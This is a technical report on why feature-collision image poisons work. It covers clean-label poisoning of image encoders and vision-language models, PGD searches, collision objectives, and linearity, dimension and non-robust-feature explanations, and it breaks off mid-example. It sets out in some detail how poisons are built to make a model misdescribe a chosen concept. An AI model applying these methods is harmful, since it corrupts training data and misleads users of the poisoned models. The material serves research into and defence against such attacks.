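# Non-robust features as the explanation for feature-collision image poisons

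## What a feature-collision poison is, and what needs explaining

A feature-collision poison is a training image that looks like one concept to a person while an image-recognition network represents it as another. An attacker makes one by changing the pixels of an ordinary photograph by amounts too small to notice. The technique is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to a model's training data to change what the model does later. It dates from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which described images that "collide" inside a network. Why such images are possible is less settled. The best-known explanation is that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict an image's content well but that a tiny change to the pixels can overturn.

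### Encoders and embeddings

An image encoder is a network that turns an image x into a list of numbers F(x), called its embedding. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as placing "semantically similar data near each other". The model it presents, from Google, produces 768 numbers per input. Two photographs of windmills should get similar lists, while a windmill and a teapot should get dissimilar ones.

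Two common measures of nearness are the straight-line distance ‖F(x) − F(y)‖₂ and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, drawn as arrows. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If all embeddings have length one, each measure determines the other, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

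Many of the encoders in use descend from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A batch of N pairs allows N² pairings of an image with a text, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the wrong ones. For image i the loss is

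−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ),

where s_ij is the cosine similarity of image i and text j, times a scale that training also adjusts. A matching term swaps the roles of images and texts, and the total averages the two. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, each step compares more than a billion pairings.

The loss is small when an image's own caption matches it better than every other caption in the batch. It has no term for small pixel changes. Radford and colleagues altered their training images only by random cropping, so nothing in training directly pushed the encoder to give a photograph and a slightly altered copy the same embedding.

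In this report, "CLIP-style encoder" means any image encoder trained to place each image's embedding near that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. This includes SigLIP, a common successor to CLIP, which was trained with a variation of the CLIP loss, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

### From encoder to vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. That mechanism can be as simple as one trainable matrix, which LLaVA, the model of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses to convert the output of a CLIP encoder into the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the converted image features much as it processes words, without access to the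 pixels.

The language model usually receives a grid of feature lists, one for each patch of the image, rather than the single summary embedding that CLIP compares with captions. For such a model, F(x) is the whole grid joined into one long list.

Developers often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest of the model. Google froze a SigLIP encoder in Gemma 3, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes frozen vision encoders in all but one size of that family. Researchers also freeze encoders for convenience. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models from 70 frozen encoders and three language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

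Freezing the encoder is far from universal. Alibaba's Qwen team froze it only for a first alignment stage and then trained all the weights together, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and Schechter Vera and colleagues found that further training of the vision encoder was critical to their model's quality. The exception in the Gemma 4 family, the 12-billion-parameter model, has no separate encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that its early-to-middle layers behave like an implicit encoder, so a collision would presumably have to happen partway through the language model. The explanation that follows applies most cleanly to models with frozen encoders.

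### Adversarial examples and the search for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change invisible to people could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily.

"Slightly" means within a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed, usually per pixel value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. In symbols, the limit is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any value in the image. An attacker may use the full budget on every value, and an image for Gemma 3's encoder has about 2.4 million of them (896 by 896 pixels, with three values each).

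The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which some quantity of interest would change if that value rose a little. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round of the search as

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(gradient) ).

Each step changes every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the quantity, and then the projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a value started at 100 and the budget is 8, the projection reduces 110 to 108. The search repeats this many times. Replacing the plus sign with a minus makes the quantity smaller instead.

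Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack eight years later, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). However, the restarts tested only whether PGD could cause any error in small image classifiers. Searching for one particular embedding is harder, so PGD may fail to find a collision even when one exists.

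### The collision and what follows from it

Most adversarial examples aim at a wrong answer. A feature collision aims at a particular embedding. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, who brought the technique to vision-language models, state the objective as

minimize ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ over x_p, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x_d is an ordinary image of the visible concept, x_o is an image of the hidden concept, whose embedding the attacker wants to copy, and x_p is the poison. The subscripts o and d stand for "original" and "destination", because after the attack the model describes images of the original concept as if they belonged to the destination concept.

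Suppose the visible concept is a lighthouse and the hidden one is a windmill. Someone starts with a lighthouse photograph x_d and searches within the budget for a version x_p whose embedding is close to that of a windmill photograph x_o. The result still looks like a lighthouse. It goes into a training set with the text "A white lighthouse on a rocky shore", and a human checker would pass the pair because the text fits the picture.

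During training, the encoder converts x_p into an embedding that resembles a windmill's. The language model receives this embedding together with the lighthouse sentence, and training adjusts the model's weights until the embedding tends to produce that sentence. When a user later uploads an unmodified photograph of a windmill, its embedding falls in the same region, and the model describes a lighthouse.

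With the encoder frozen, a perfect collision, F(x_p) = F(x_o), would make training on the poison change the weights exactly as training on the windmill photograph with the lighthouse sentence would. The poison would then be equivalent to an ordinary mislabeled example. This equivalence no longer holds if the encoder is trainable. Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining changed a network's early layers until the poison's representation had moved back among images of its visible class.

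### Three separate questions

The chain from pixels to lighthouse descriptions takes several things for granted, and an explanation of one need not explain the others.

The existence question is why a small enough perturbation exists. Changing each pixel value by 3% leaves a lighthouse looking like a lighthouse, yet the same change has to move the image's embedding most of the way to that of a windmill. This is surprising because one might expect an encoder that sorts images by meaning to respond to such changes about as little as people do.

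The generalization question concerns images that were not used to make the poison. The search matches the poison's embedding to that of one windmill photograph, but the attack succeeds only if the model also misdescribes other windmills, in other light and from other angles. If the collision is perfect and the encoder is frozen, this is the familiar question of how far a model generalizes from mislabeled examples. Real collisions are imperfect, so the poison's embedding mixes what remains of the lighthouse with what the perturbation added. It then matters whether the added part is common to windmills in general or specific to that one photograph.

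An explanation must also cover why a poison can work on an encoder that the attacker never used. The objective includes only one encoder, F. Another encoder has different weights and perhaps embeddings of a different length, so there is no obvious reason why a perturbation that exploits the details of F should affect it. Yet Xu and colleagues found that poisons made with one vision-language model generally still worked, though less strongly, on another with a different encoder. They attributed this to the "likely" influence of adversarial transferability, the known tendency of adversarial examples to fool several models at once. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already reported this tendency in 2013, even between networks trained on different sets of examples. This connects the finding to a known phenomenon but doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer.

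Non-robust features are appealing partly because they would answer all three questions together. If the perturbation adds a faint pattern that really correlates with windmills, the pattern is small enough to fit the budget, other windmill photographs contain it too, and a second encoder may well have learned to use it. A flaw peculiar to one encoder could explain why such a perturbation exists, but little else.

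### Measuring how close a collision comes

Two quantities help to keep "the embedding moved a long way" apart from "the embedding arrived". The displacement ratio is the farthest that an embedding can move within the budget, divided by the typical distance between the embeddings of two images:

average over x of max ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, divided by the average over x₁, x₂ of ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖₂.

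It adapts a measure R(f) from *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They devised it to compare individual network layers while discussing why some networks are better than others at transferring the style of one picture to another. They called it the robustness of a layer, although a higher value means a less robust layer. Here it applies to a whole encoder. The maximum is estimated with PGD, so any measured value is a lower bound.

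The other quantity has no standard name; call it the residual distance. It is the distance left between poison and target after the search, as a share of the distance at the start:

‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ / ‖F(x_d) − F(x_o)‖₂.

A value of 0 means a perfect collision, and 1 means no progress. Dividing by the starting distance makes values comparable across encoders, whose embeddings differ in length and magnitude. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) normalizes its feature distances for a similar reason. How small the residual must be depends on how tightly real images cluster. In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped the search early only if the poison came closer to its target than any two training images were to each other.

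A displacement ratio above 1 does not guarantee that collisions are available. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, with the lighthouse at (0, 0) and the windmill at (10, 0), and two images typically lie 10 units apart. Suppose also that the embeddings reachable within the budget fill an ellipse around the lighthouse that extends 12 units up and down but only 3 units left and right, and that the same holds around every other image. The displacement ratio is then 12/10 = 1.2. But the reachable point nearest to the windmill is (3, 0), which is still 7 units away, so the residual distance is 0.7. A reachable point farthest from the lighthouse, such as (0, 12), is about 15.6 units from the windmill, which is more than the starting distance of 10. If the ellipse were rotated by 90 degrees, the windmill would be within reach, but the ratio would still be 1.2.

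A ratio below 1 does not rule out collisions either. If the budget allows 6 units in every direction, the ratio is 0.6, but a target only 4 units away is still easy to hit. So similar concepts should collide more readily than dissimilar ones, other things being equal.

The ratio also depends on how an encoder spreads its embeddings, so a high ratio can reflect crowded embeddings as much as sensitivity to pixels. Schechter Vera and colleagues note that embedding spaces tend to form narrow cones, and they add a term to their loss to counteract this. Suppose embeddings have length one and a perturbation moves them by 0.7. If two images typically have a cosine similarity of 0.8, as they might in a narrow cone, their embeddings lie about 0.63 apart and the ratio is 1.1. The ratio falls to 0.5 if the typical similarity is 0, because the embeddings then lie about 1.41 apart.

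An attacker has more freedom when an image's embedding only has to move away from its original position than when it has to reach a particular target, such as windmills. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP^2-VL*, need mainly distance. They perturb private photographs so that a model trained on them learns less about the people they show, and they push each embedding toward its exact opposite, which they chose because it is far away and not for any meaning of its own. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports an experiment with a particular target, a search for perturbations that would move 200 photographs toward the concept of a coconut in the visual encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. With a budget of 16/255, twice what Xu and colleagues used, the search reached its loss threshold on only 47 of them. The target was a short caption and not another image's embedding, the threshold was a matter of choice,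 and a different search might have succeeded more often.

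## 2013 to 2018: the first collisions, and explanations from linearity and dimension

The first adversarial examples already aimed at a chosen answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Christian Szegedy and six colleagues picked a wrong label l and searched for a small perturbation r that minimized

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while every pixel value stayed in its valid range. The loss is low when the network assigns the label l, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The search succeeded on every image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, labeled every perturbed picture an ostrich.

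Random noise is far less effective than a tailored perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Tailored perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one network misread every digit. Random noise five times as large made the same network misread only 5% of them.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial examples sit in extremely rare pockets that are nonetheless scattered everywhere, much as the rational numbers are among the reals. It also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A product that large doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would have ruled them out.

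### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, a simpler explanation than the scattered pockets it rejected. Much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, w·x = Σ w_i x_i. If every input may change by at most ε, the perturbation that raises the sum most adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. The sum then rises by ε Σ|w_i|, which equals εmn for n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. With more pixels, the sum rises further even though ε stays the same.

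A color image of 336 by 336 pixels has d = 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values, and √d is about 582. Take a direction of length one whose entries all have the same size, so that each is +1/√d or −1/√d. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst perturbation moves the image's projection onto that direction by

d × ε × (1/√d) = ε√d ≈ 18.3.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the projection typically moves by ε, about 0.03, which is why random noise works much less well than a search.

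Whether 18.3 is a lot depends on how much photographs differ along the same direction. Suppose two photographs typically differ by 0.3 per value. If the signs of the direction are unrelated to image content, their projections typically differ by about 0.3 as well, and the perturbation moves an image 60 times as far. But if all the signs are positive, the projection is 582 times the average brightness. Two photographs whose brightness differs by 0.2 are then 116 apart, and 18.3 is a minor change. So a large number of pixels is not enough; the network also has to respond strongly to directions along which natural images hardly vary, and linearity alone does not explain why training would produce such a network.

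The main evidence for linearity was that a crude attack worked. The fast gradient sign method is a single step of PGD that uses the whole budget, which would be the best possible attack on a linear model. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but the digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them. Training the deeper network on such examples lowered its error on them to 17.9%, while training it on images with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%.

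### Matching representations instead of labels

Researchers made hand-designed image features collide before they did so with the features of deep networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* recounts that Tatu and colleagues had used adversarial noise to make any two images nearly identical in SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patterns. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) did the same for deep networks in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They perturbed a source image, which supplies the visible concept, to minimize the distance between its internal representation and that of a guide image, which supplies the hidden concept. They usually limited the change to each pixel to 10/255 of the pixel range.

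The search did not use labels, but matching the guide's representation usually produced the guide's label as well. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures and altered the source in each pair to match the guide in a 4,096-number layer near the end of Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet. Caffenet never gave the altered picture the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

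The collisions were also close. The average residual distance in that layer was 0.32 with a budget of 5/255 and 0.12 with 10/255, and in 71% of pairs the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors. An attack can change a classifier's label without matching features this closely. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) found that ordinary adversarial examples, which are made to change only the label, still carry high-level information about the original image in a network's deep features.

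Sabour and colleagues then tested whether linearity could explain their collisions. They replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the source image and searched for a collision there. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the starting distance from the guide. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which one set of weights describes the network over the whole budget. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the network is linear in patches, because a search that recalculates the gradient at every step can follow the weights as they change from patch to patch.

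A second test bears on the whole idea of learned features. Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random weights, so that it had learned nothing from any image, and searched again. They used plain random weights and also orthogonal ones, which they derived from the plain ones. These are the average residual distances with a budget of 10/255:

| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Trained | Orthogonal random weights | Plain random weights |
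|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

In FC7, a layer near the end of the network, images collided as closely with orthogonal random weights as with trained ones. A close collision therefore does not require the network to have learned any feature, robust or otherwise, and Sabour and colleagues concluded that the architecture may be partly responsible. This matters more for the existence question than for the other two. A network with random weights has no region of its embedding space devoted to windmills, so a collision in it gives no reason to expect an effect on other windmill photographs or on a different encoder.

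The method sometimes failed. With handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, the budget sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible. The search also often stalled on a version of Caffenet fine-tuned on photographic styles.

### From collision to poison

*Poison Frogs* put such an image into a training set with a label that matched what it visibly showed. Shafahi and colleagues searched for a poison x that matched a target photograph t, whose label they wanted to change, in the layer just before the class scores. Instead of setting a hard limit on visible changes, they used a penalty, β‖x − b‖², where b is the base photograph that x should resemble.

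In the first experiment, they froze all but the last layer of InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 pictures of each. They added one poison and checked whether the network mislabeled the target photograph. It did so in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, while accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. An earlier method had a 57% success rate on the same task. The success rate was still 100% when they replaced the penalty with a hard limit of 2/255 per pixel value.

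These conditions favored the attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights for each class and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues noted this and warned that 100% success is not generally achievable. The target was also the same photograph that the poison was made to match, so the experiment did not test whether other fish would be classified as dogs.

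When they retrained every layer, a single poison failed. They switched to a small AlexNet and to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and used 50 poisons made from different base images. Before the search they also blended the target into each base image as a watermark at 30% opacity:

b ← 0.3·t + 0.7·b.

The attack combined the search, a variety of base images and a watermark, all of which were necessary. It made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. With poisons made from frog images, the network classified randomly chosen airplanes as frogs 53% of the time. This rose to 70% when the targets were the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

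The watermark makes these results hard to use as evidence about imperceptible perturbations. A 30% blend can change a pixel value by up to 76/255, nearly ten times a budget of 8/255, and it leaves a faint copy of the target in the poison. Only the experiment with frozen layers relies on a small perturbation alone.

*MetaPoison* (2020) describes feature collision as the dominant approach to clean-label poisoning at the time. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* notes, however, that until 2019 researchers had demonstrated clean-label poisons only with complete knowledge of the victim's model. They had not yet tested whether a poison would work on an unfamiliar encoder.

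### The smallest collision in a linear encoder

For a linear encoder, z = Wx, the smallest perturbation that produces a collision has an exact formula. Let W have k rows and d columns, one row for each number in the embedding. The lighthouse photograph x_d has the embedding z_d and the windmill photograph x_o has z_o. A collision requires W(x_d + δ) = z_o, or equivalently

Wδ = z_o − z_d.

If k is smaller than d and no row of W is a combination of the others, infinitely many perturbations δ satisfy this. Any two of them differ by some vector n with Wn = 0, a change that has no effect on the embedding. Such a vector is at right angles to every row of W, so adding it to a combination of rows can only make the perturbation longer. The shortest solution is therefore a combination of rows and nothing else:

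δ = W⁺(z_o − z_d), with W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹.

W⁺ is called the pseudoinverse of W. The singular value decomposition shows what makes δ short. It describes W by k perpendicular input directions v_i, k perpendicular output directions u_i and k singular values σ_i. A change of length one along v_i moves the embedding by σ_i along u_i. In these terms,

‖δ‖² = Σ_i ( u_i·(z_o − z_d) )² / σ_i².

So the perturbation is small if the gap between the two embeddings lies along output directions with large singular values. Closing a gap of 10 takes a perturbation of length 0.1 where σ is 100, but one of length 20 where σ is 0.5. A length of 20 is too long, because changing each value in a 336×336 RGB image by at most 8/255 gives a perturbation of length at most 18.3.

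The largest singular value determines how far the embedding can move for a perturbation of given length, and so sets the displacement ratio. A collision also depends on the smaller singular values, unless the gap has no component along the corresponding directions. Limits like those Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet use only the largest singular value in each layer, so they are little help in judging whether a particular target is within reach.

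There is a catch in reading the formula as "large singular values make collisions easy". The gap between the embeddings itself comes from W, since u_i·(z_o − z_d) = σ_i v_i·(x_o − x_d). After substitution the singular values cancel:

δ = Σ_i ( v_i·(x_o − x_d) ) v_i.

The perturbation δ is the part of the pixel difference between windmill and lighthouse that affects the embedding. Doubling every singular value spreads the embeddings out but leaves δ unchanged. A small perturbation is enough for a collision when an encoder distinguishes images along directions in which their pixels barely differ, and such an encoder needs large singular values along those directions to keep the embeddings well separated. The brightness example led to the same condition, and again the algebra doesn't explain why training would favor those directions.

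### Counting dimensions

The 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14 maps an image to an embedding of 768 numbers, according to Radford and colleagues' table of model sizes, or one number for every 441 pixel values. If the encoder were linear and the difference between two photographs were spread evenly over all directions, the shortest colliding perturbation would be √441 = 21 times smaller than the difference. A typical difference of 0.3 per value would shrink to 0.014, or 3.6/255. Some values would change by more than 8/255, but most would not.

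Real photographs differ mainly in smooth, large-scale patterns such as brightness and outline, so their differences are not spread evenly. If an encoder's 768 directions covered those patterns, a collision would require a much larger perturbation than the even-spread assumption implies.

The patch features that a vision-language model receives, by contrast, contain more numbers than the image has pixel values. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder to divide the image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch has a vector of 1,024 numbers, the internal width that Radford and colleagues list, which makes 589,824 numbers in total, or 1.7 times the number of pixel values. A linear encoder with that many outputs could preserve every detail of the image. If it did, the only exact collision would be δ = x_o − x_d, which turns the lighthouse photograph into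 the windmill photograph.

So a count of dimensions cannot guarantee a collision at the level of patches. It doesn't rule out a useful one either, because an approximate match may be enough and the language model may ignore much of the grid. Sabour and colleagues' results show that the count is a poor guide to how close a collision will be. Caffenet takes in 154,587 pixel values. Its Conv2 layer has more numbers than that and its Norm2 layer has only 43,264, yet the trained network's residual distance was 0.66 in both. Collisions were closer in another layer, which has 64,896 numbers, than in Norm2. Measurements on CLIP-style encoders, which began in 2021, are a better basis for a judgment.

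### Arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable

In 2018 two groups argued from geometry that small harmful perturbations exist for any classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

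In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Even so, a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that a sphere in many dimensions has nearly all its surface close to any equator. Each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√n. Errors that cover a given share of the surface are as far as possible from most points when they form a cap around a pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface starts only 2.3/√n above the equator, which is about 0.1 when n is 500. Gilmer and colleagues used this to prove that if a model is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse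 of the normal distribution function.

The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere and that the model makes some errors. The second assumption does not always hold. A simpler network whose structure suited the task learned it perfectly and had no adversarial examples, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gave another way to classify the spheres robustly.

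The first assumption is the bigger problem for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away, much closer than its error rate required. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extended the bound from spheres to other distributions, including bell-shaped ones stretched in some directions, but the result still depends on how widely the data spread.

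Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, a group that included four of the *Poison Frogs* authors, moved the argument to images, treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. They assumed that the classifier labels every point in the cube, that the class in question takes up at most half of it, and that the probability density of the class never exceeds some number U_c. An even spread over the whole cube has U_c = 1. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or lies within a Euclidean distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

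1 − U_c · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For ε = 18.3, the length of the largest perturbation within 8/255 at 336 pixels, the factor multiplying U_c is about 10⁻⁹¹², but U_c can be large enough to make the bound vacuous. If the images of a class fill a region that spans half the range of every pixel value, U_c is 2 to the power of 338,688, or about 10 to the power of 102,000. The bound is informative only if the region spans more than 99.4% of the range of each value, and images like that would be close to pure static. Nobody knows U_c for real photographs, but it must be enormous because neighboring pixels are strongly correlated.

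The result is weaker still when the limit applies to the change in each pixel value. With ε = 8/255, the formula for this case gives a guaranteed probability below zero, even when U_c is 1. According to the paper, some sets nearly match the bound, so no proof could improve it much for classifiers in general.

They also found that having more pixels does not in itself make images easier to attack. Enlarging digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Classifiers with ordinary training did become much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but they attributed this to weak training. Comparing enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 pictures was more telling, because the two are nearly the same size (3,136 pixels and 3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without training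 on adversarial examples. They explained this by arguing that CIFAR-10 pictures are more varied and so have a lower U_c.

These theorems concern any wrong label, whereas a collision needs a particular one. The lemma behind the cube theorem partly covers this case, because it applies to small targets too. At least half of all points in the cube lie within a distance of 1.9 of a region that fills only a millionth of it. But nearly all those points look like static, and photographs are a tiny share of the cube, so the lemma does not guarantee that a lighthouse is among the points close to the windmill region.

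### Transfer and the chosen concept

Linearity offers a partial explanation of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that different networks learn to resemble the same linear classifier because they train on the same kind of data, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. They made adversarial digits with a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Some of this agreement may just reflect which digits look alike, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

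Shared training images alone cannot explain the shared weights. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for one network and enlarged to 0.1 per pixel gave the other a 43% error rate, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Something common to both halves must make the networks respond to the same faint patterns, but none of these explanations identifies it.

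Linearity and dimension also don't explain how a poison made with one encoder could represent a chosen concept in another. Other networks misclassified 54% of Sabour and colleagues' altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. To teach a model with a second encoder that windmills are lighthouses, a perturbation has to contain something which that encoder also associates with windmills. Merely disrupting the encoder would not be enough. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations do contain something of this kind, namely non-robust features.

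## 2019: the case that models rely on predictive but brittle features

Neither linearity nor dimension explains why training would make a network respond strongly to patterns that hardly vary from one photograph to the next. Ilyas and colleagues argued that such patterns can be highly predictive of what a photograph shows, so training that rewards only accuracy makes a network use them, however faint they are. An attacker can then change the network's output by reversing these patterns, without changing anything a person would notice.

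### Many weak clues and one strong one

Some of the same researchers had worked out this idea on an artificial task a year earlier, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The task is to predict a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of d other inputs is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where η is very small.

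Averaging the weak inputs cancels most of the noise. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong input does. But an attacker who can change each input by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, making its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong input, which is +1 or −1.

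The small changes add up just as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from linearity, but this account adds a reason for the weights. Each weak input carries a little information about the label, so a very accurate classifier has to use these inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under the attack. With p at 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. This is because an attacked example with a correct strong input looks exactly like a natural example of the other class with a wrong strong input, so a classifier that gets nearly all the natural examples right must get most of the attacked ones wrong. The bound holds even with unlimited training data. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or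 without the attack.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from the worst perturbation a search can find for each image, gave those pixels no weight. They added that with limited training data, some brittle weights could reflect noise rather than real information.

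### Useful features, robust or not

Ilyas and colleagues turned the distinction into general definitions. A feature is any function f that converts an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. For convenience they scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and labels are again +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

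E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

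Ordinary training doesn't distinguish the two kinds. In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights w_f and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss that rewards correct predictions is

−E[ y·( b + Σ_f w_f f(x) ) ] = −b·E[y] − Σ_f w_f·E[ y·f(x) ].

Each feature enters the loss only through its usefulness, E[y·f(x)], so the loss does not depend on the feature's value on a perturbed image, f(x + δ). Practical losses are more complicated, but they also evaluate the classifier only on unperturbed images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on x with the largest loss on any allowed x + δ, so putting weight on a non-robust feature can increase the loss overall.

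Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their definitions. Suppose a feature is the sum of a robust clue, such as furriness, and a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The sum correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the fragile pattern, so the feature counts as useful and non-robust. But the fragile pattern itself is not predictive, and a model's sensitivity to it is a bug in the sense used in this debate. The definitions treat this case the same way as one in which a single clue is both predictive and fragile, so distinguishing the two requires an experiment.

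### Two measures of distance

A second artificial task gives the missing reason why training favors directions in which images barely differ. Each class follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with mean +μ for one class and −μ for the other. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the inputs spread and how they vary together. The most likely class for an input x is then

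sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ ).

If the inputs are independent, the weight on input i is its mean μ_i divided by its variance σ_i². An input with a small mean can therefore have a large weight if its variance is even smaller.

Take two independent inputs. Input A has means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Input B has means of +0.05 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The classes are much closer together in B, but B hardly varies within a class, so it is the better clue. Its sign alone gives the right class 99.4% of the time, compared with 84% for A. The weights are 1/1² = 1 and 0.05/0.02² = 125, and at the positive mean the score is

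1 × 1 + 125 × 0.05 = 7.25.

Moving B by 0.1, from 0.05 to −0.05, changes it to

1 × 1 + 125 × (−0.05) = −5.25,

and the classifier switches to the other class. A has not changed at all.

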